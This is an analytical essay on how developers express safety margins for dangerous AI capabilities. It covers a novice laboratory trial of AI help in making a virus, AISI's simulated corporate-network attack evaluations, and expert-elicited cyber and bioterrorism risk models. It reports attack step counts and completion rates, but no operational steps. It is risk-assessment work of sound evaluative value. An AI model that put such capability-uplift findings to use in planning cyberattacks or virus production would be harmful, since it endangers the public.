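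Effective compute works as a unit of safety if dangerous skills improve smoothly with general scaling. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute assumes that a model just short of the next test isn't much more dangerous than the last one it tested. Developers usually support this assumption by looking for precursors, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes two ways this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous skill may be smaller than expected, so the model crosses it between tests. Or both may appear together because they have a common cause, so even frequent testing would give no advance warning. The paper adds that a better elicitation method could improve both skills at once, without any increase in compute.

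Measuring risk in benchmark points means assuming that the test questions represent the harmful task. If a model correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions, it will probably do about as well on more questions from that set. But real attackers can choose targets that suit the model, or use it in ways the testers never tried, which would make it more dangerous than its score suggests. The score may also overstate the danger if attackers face obstacles that the questions leave out.

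Using task length as the unit assumes that harm depends on long independent work. This is reasonable for breaking into a large network, but some crimes consist of short tasks repeated many times. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much AI raises the expected losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. At the capability level of late 2025, the largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. The paper attributes this to AI already helping to write personalized emails and gather information about targets, neither of which requires a long time horizon. Conversely, a model could have a long time horizon in software but be little help with laboratory work.

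A margin in months depends only on the date when a model crosses the threshold. That suits a company that has to finish a safeguard by then. But two models that cross on the same day have the same margin, even if one stops just past the threshold and the other goes far beyond it. The unit also leaves out any risk that builds up before the crossing. That risk is small on the sharp curve, but on the smooth curve it is already half the threshold risk at 5 points below the threshold.

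### A laboratory trial with novices

Direct evidence about R(C) is rare, because nobody can run an experiment on catastrophes. The closest substitute is a trial that measures how much AI helps people with a task that resembles part of an attack. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial so far in a physical laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

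The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

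More sensitive measures suggested a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how rare success was, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

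The trial is good evidence against treating benchmark points as a measure of help to novices. Leading models already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet few of the novices who used them finished the sequence. Unlike the people who write benchmark questions, beginners often don't know the technical terms and can't recognize a wrong answer.

The trial reveals much less about the shape of R. It compares no AI with the AI of mid-2025, which gives two points on the capability axis and no data on more capable models. A small difference between the two points would fit the leveling-off curve if hands-on skill is the bottleneck, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But it would also fit the low end of a sharp rise, since the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and a better model could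 remove that obstacle. Hong and colleagues note that specialized biology tools released since the trial make fewer such errors.

The effect may be weak partly because users failed to elicit the models' full capabilities. Participants had four hours of training with AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which is evidence against this explanation.

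Completing the tasks also differs from causing harm. The trial left out acquiring materials, simplified the DNA assembly and didn't require anyone to join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. More broadly, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts say AI's contribution is hard to quantify at all because of uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge (skills that people learn by practice and can't easily write down).

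### A simulated network attack

Hacking is easier to test from beginning to end, because the whole attack can run on computers. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

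Mythos Preview was 38% better than the next best model when measured in steps, but the rate of completed attacks rose from zero to 30%. An attacker who wants control of the network cares mainly about completing the attack, so steady progress in steps can hide a sudden change in risk.

The averages also suggest that most of the improvement came from a few runs that got past the point where others stalled and went on to finish. The ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of those. The seven failures averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. This pattern would be expected if a few hard steps stop most attempts, so that getting past them produces a sharp rise. With only ten attempts, however, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

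AISI reports that a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model during its development) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulation no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10. The increase from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could be chance, but the Cooling Tower result is harder to explain by chance. AISI concludes that large changes in capability don't always require a new model release. A developer that times its next test only from the release of a new model could miss such a change.

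These results describe the chance that an attack succeeds once someone starts it, in a network that AISI designed. Real companies have defenders who may notice and respond to an intruder. AISI is building harder tests with active defenses, according to The Decoder, but until it publishes them, how much defenders would change completion rates is unknown. A completion rate also doesn't measure how many people would try such an attack or how much damage each success would do.

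Epoch AI reports that the skeptics who compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview also drew a conclusion about real risk, pointing out that the launch of GPT-5.5 didn't lead to a catastrophe. That is evidence against a very high risk, but weak evidence against the levels that matter here, because a catastrophe with a 1% annual probability has a 99% chance of not happening in a given year. Safeguards on the released model might also have reduced the risk without changing the model's underlying capability.

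### Allowances stated as risk

If harm is what matters, a developer could state every allowance directly as a probability or an expected loss. METR's one-hour bound from 2024, which came with a 0.1% risk, was an early attempt to connect a capability figure with a probability. SaferAI has since tried to estimate much more of the curve for cyberattacks. Its method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method.
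2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate those four factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Pick benchmarks that could indicate how much AI would change the factors.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest that the AI could reliably solve.
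6. Combine the answers by drawing many random samples from the experts' ranges, which produces a distribution of expected annual losses.

The four factors multiply, so modest changes compound. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises every factor by 20%, the loss roughly doubles, to $20.7 million.

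The experts' answers in step 5 amount to estimates of R at several levels of capability. In the cyber study, the levels came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated losses were higher with the AI of the time than without it, and significantly higher again with a future AI that could solve everything in the benchmarks. The reasons given for this second rise often involve narrow bottlenecks. In attacks on large infrastructure, for example, AI was expected to contribute little until it could help with sophisticated exploits.

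Most of these judgments came from a language model. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part assessed one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten. Their curve also rose steadily with task difficulty, while the simulated one went up and down.

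The study also doesn't model how defenders would respond to AI, and it probably understates rare, very costly attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they argue that publishing the numbers is still useful because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes a similar calculation for attacks in which one person or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. In his scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

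In this model, the number of people who could make the virus without getting caught rises 11-fold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, mainly because the newly capable people are less likely to try. The model keeps several other factors the same regardless of what the AI can do, including the chance that an outbreak spreads. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with such AI is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals his central estimate for the risk without it. Eleven outside reviewers gave somewhat lower median estimates of 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it.

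The difference between the two groups in the laboratory trial was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7. A ten-point gain lies outside that interval, which suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of Righetti's scenario for users like these. The comparison is rough because the trial used simplified tasks and a different virus, and most participants were undergraduates.

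Allowances measured as increases in risk generally can't be added together. For example, a model on the sharp curve might be 11 points below the threshold, with 6 points of growth and an elicitation shortfall of 5 points. Growth alone would raise the risk by 0.013 percentage points and the shortfall alone by 0.005, which add up to about 0.018. Together they bring the model to the threshold, where the risk is 1%, more than 50 times that sum. A developer should therefore add the allowances on a capability scale and then convert the total into risk.

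Expressing the result as risk still requires an estimate of the elicitation shortfall, because the calculation starts from a benchmark score. Murray and colleagues point out that weak elicitation would lower the risk estimates in every scenario at once, and they expect it to outweigh any other source of error.

### One unit or several

One argument against a single capability unit is that threats differ. In the laboratory trial, AI seemed to help more with growing cells than with assembling DNA. The network attack depended on completing a long chain of computer tasks. A general capability scale can miss a gain in only one of these skills. SaferAI also found no common pattern across its nine cyber scenarios, and the factor that raised risk most in one scenario was often unimportant in another.

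If a test gives only a lower limit on capability, converting its result into compute, hours or months still gives only a lower limit. The conversion may even mislead readers, because a figure such as "19 months" looks like a finding about the model when part of it is a guess about attackers. Two developers could also report the same 20-point margin when one had measured 15 of the points and the other only 5, and readers couldn't tell this from the total.

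A developer that refuses to convert its allowances to a common unit still makes a judgment about their total. Suppose it releases a model 10 points below a threshold and expects 6 points of growth before the next test. It has implicitly decided that elicitation shortfall, later enhancement and noise will together use up less than 4 points. If it never writes that number down, nobody can check it, and the developer may not notice when new agent software adds 7 points. An explicit conversion can be badly wrong, but critics can name the rate they dispute and recalculate the total. Publishing the separate allowances and their ranges next to the sum is a better response to the danger of false precision than leaving the sum out.

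A compromise is to use a separate unit for each threat. For hacking, a developer could state all four allowances in doublings of a cyber time horizon, or in completion rates on a set of simulated networks. For biology, it could use the success rate of novices in a laboratory trial, although trials take months and the results may be out of date by the time they end. Each margin would have its own threshold, and a model would have to stay within all of them, so spare room on one threat couldn't make up for a shortage on another, as it could if the developer averaged the margins.

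A developer would still need a common quantity to compare or combine threats, and probability works well for this. The chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than the sum of the chances of each kind, whether or not they are related. A developer that accepts a total risk of 0.1% could therefore allow 0.05% for hacking, 0.02% for biology and 0.03% for everything else. It would then need an estimate of R for each threat to turn that threat's share into a capability threshold. SaferAI tried to estimate total risk but did not reach a figure, because each scenario needed so much detail that nine of them covered only part of one field.
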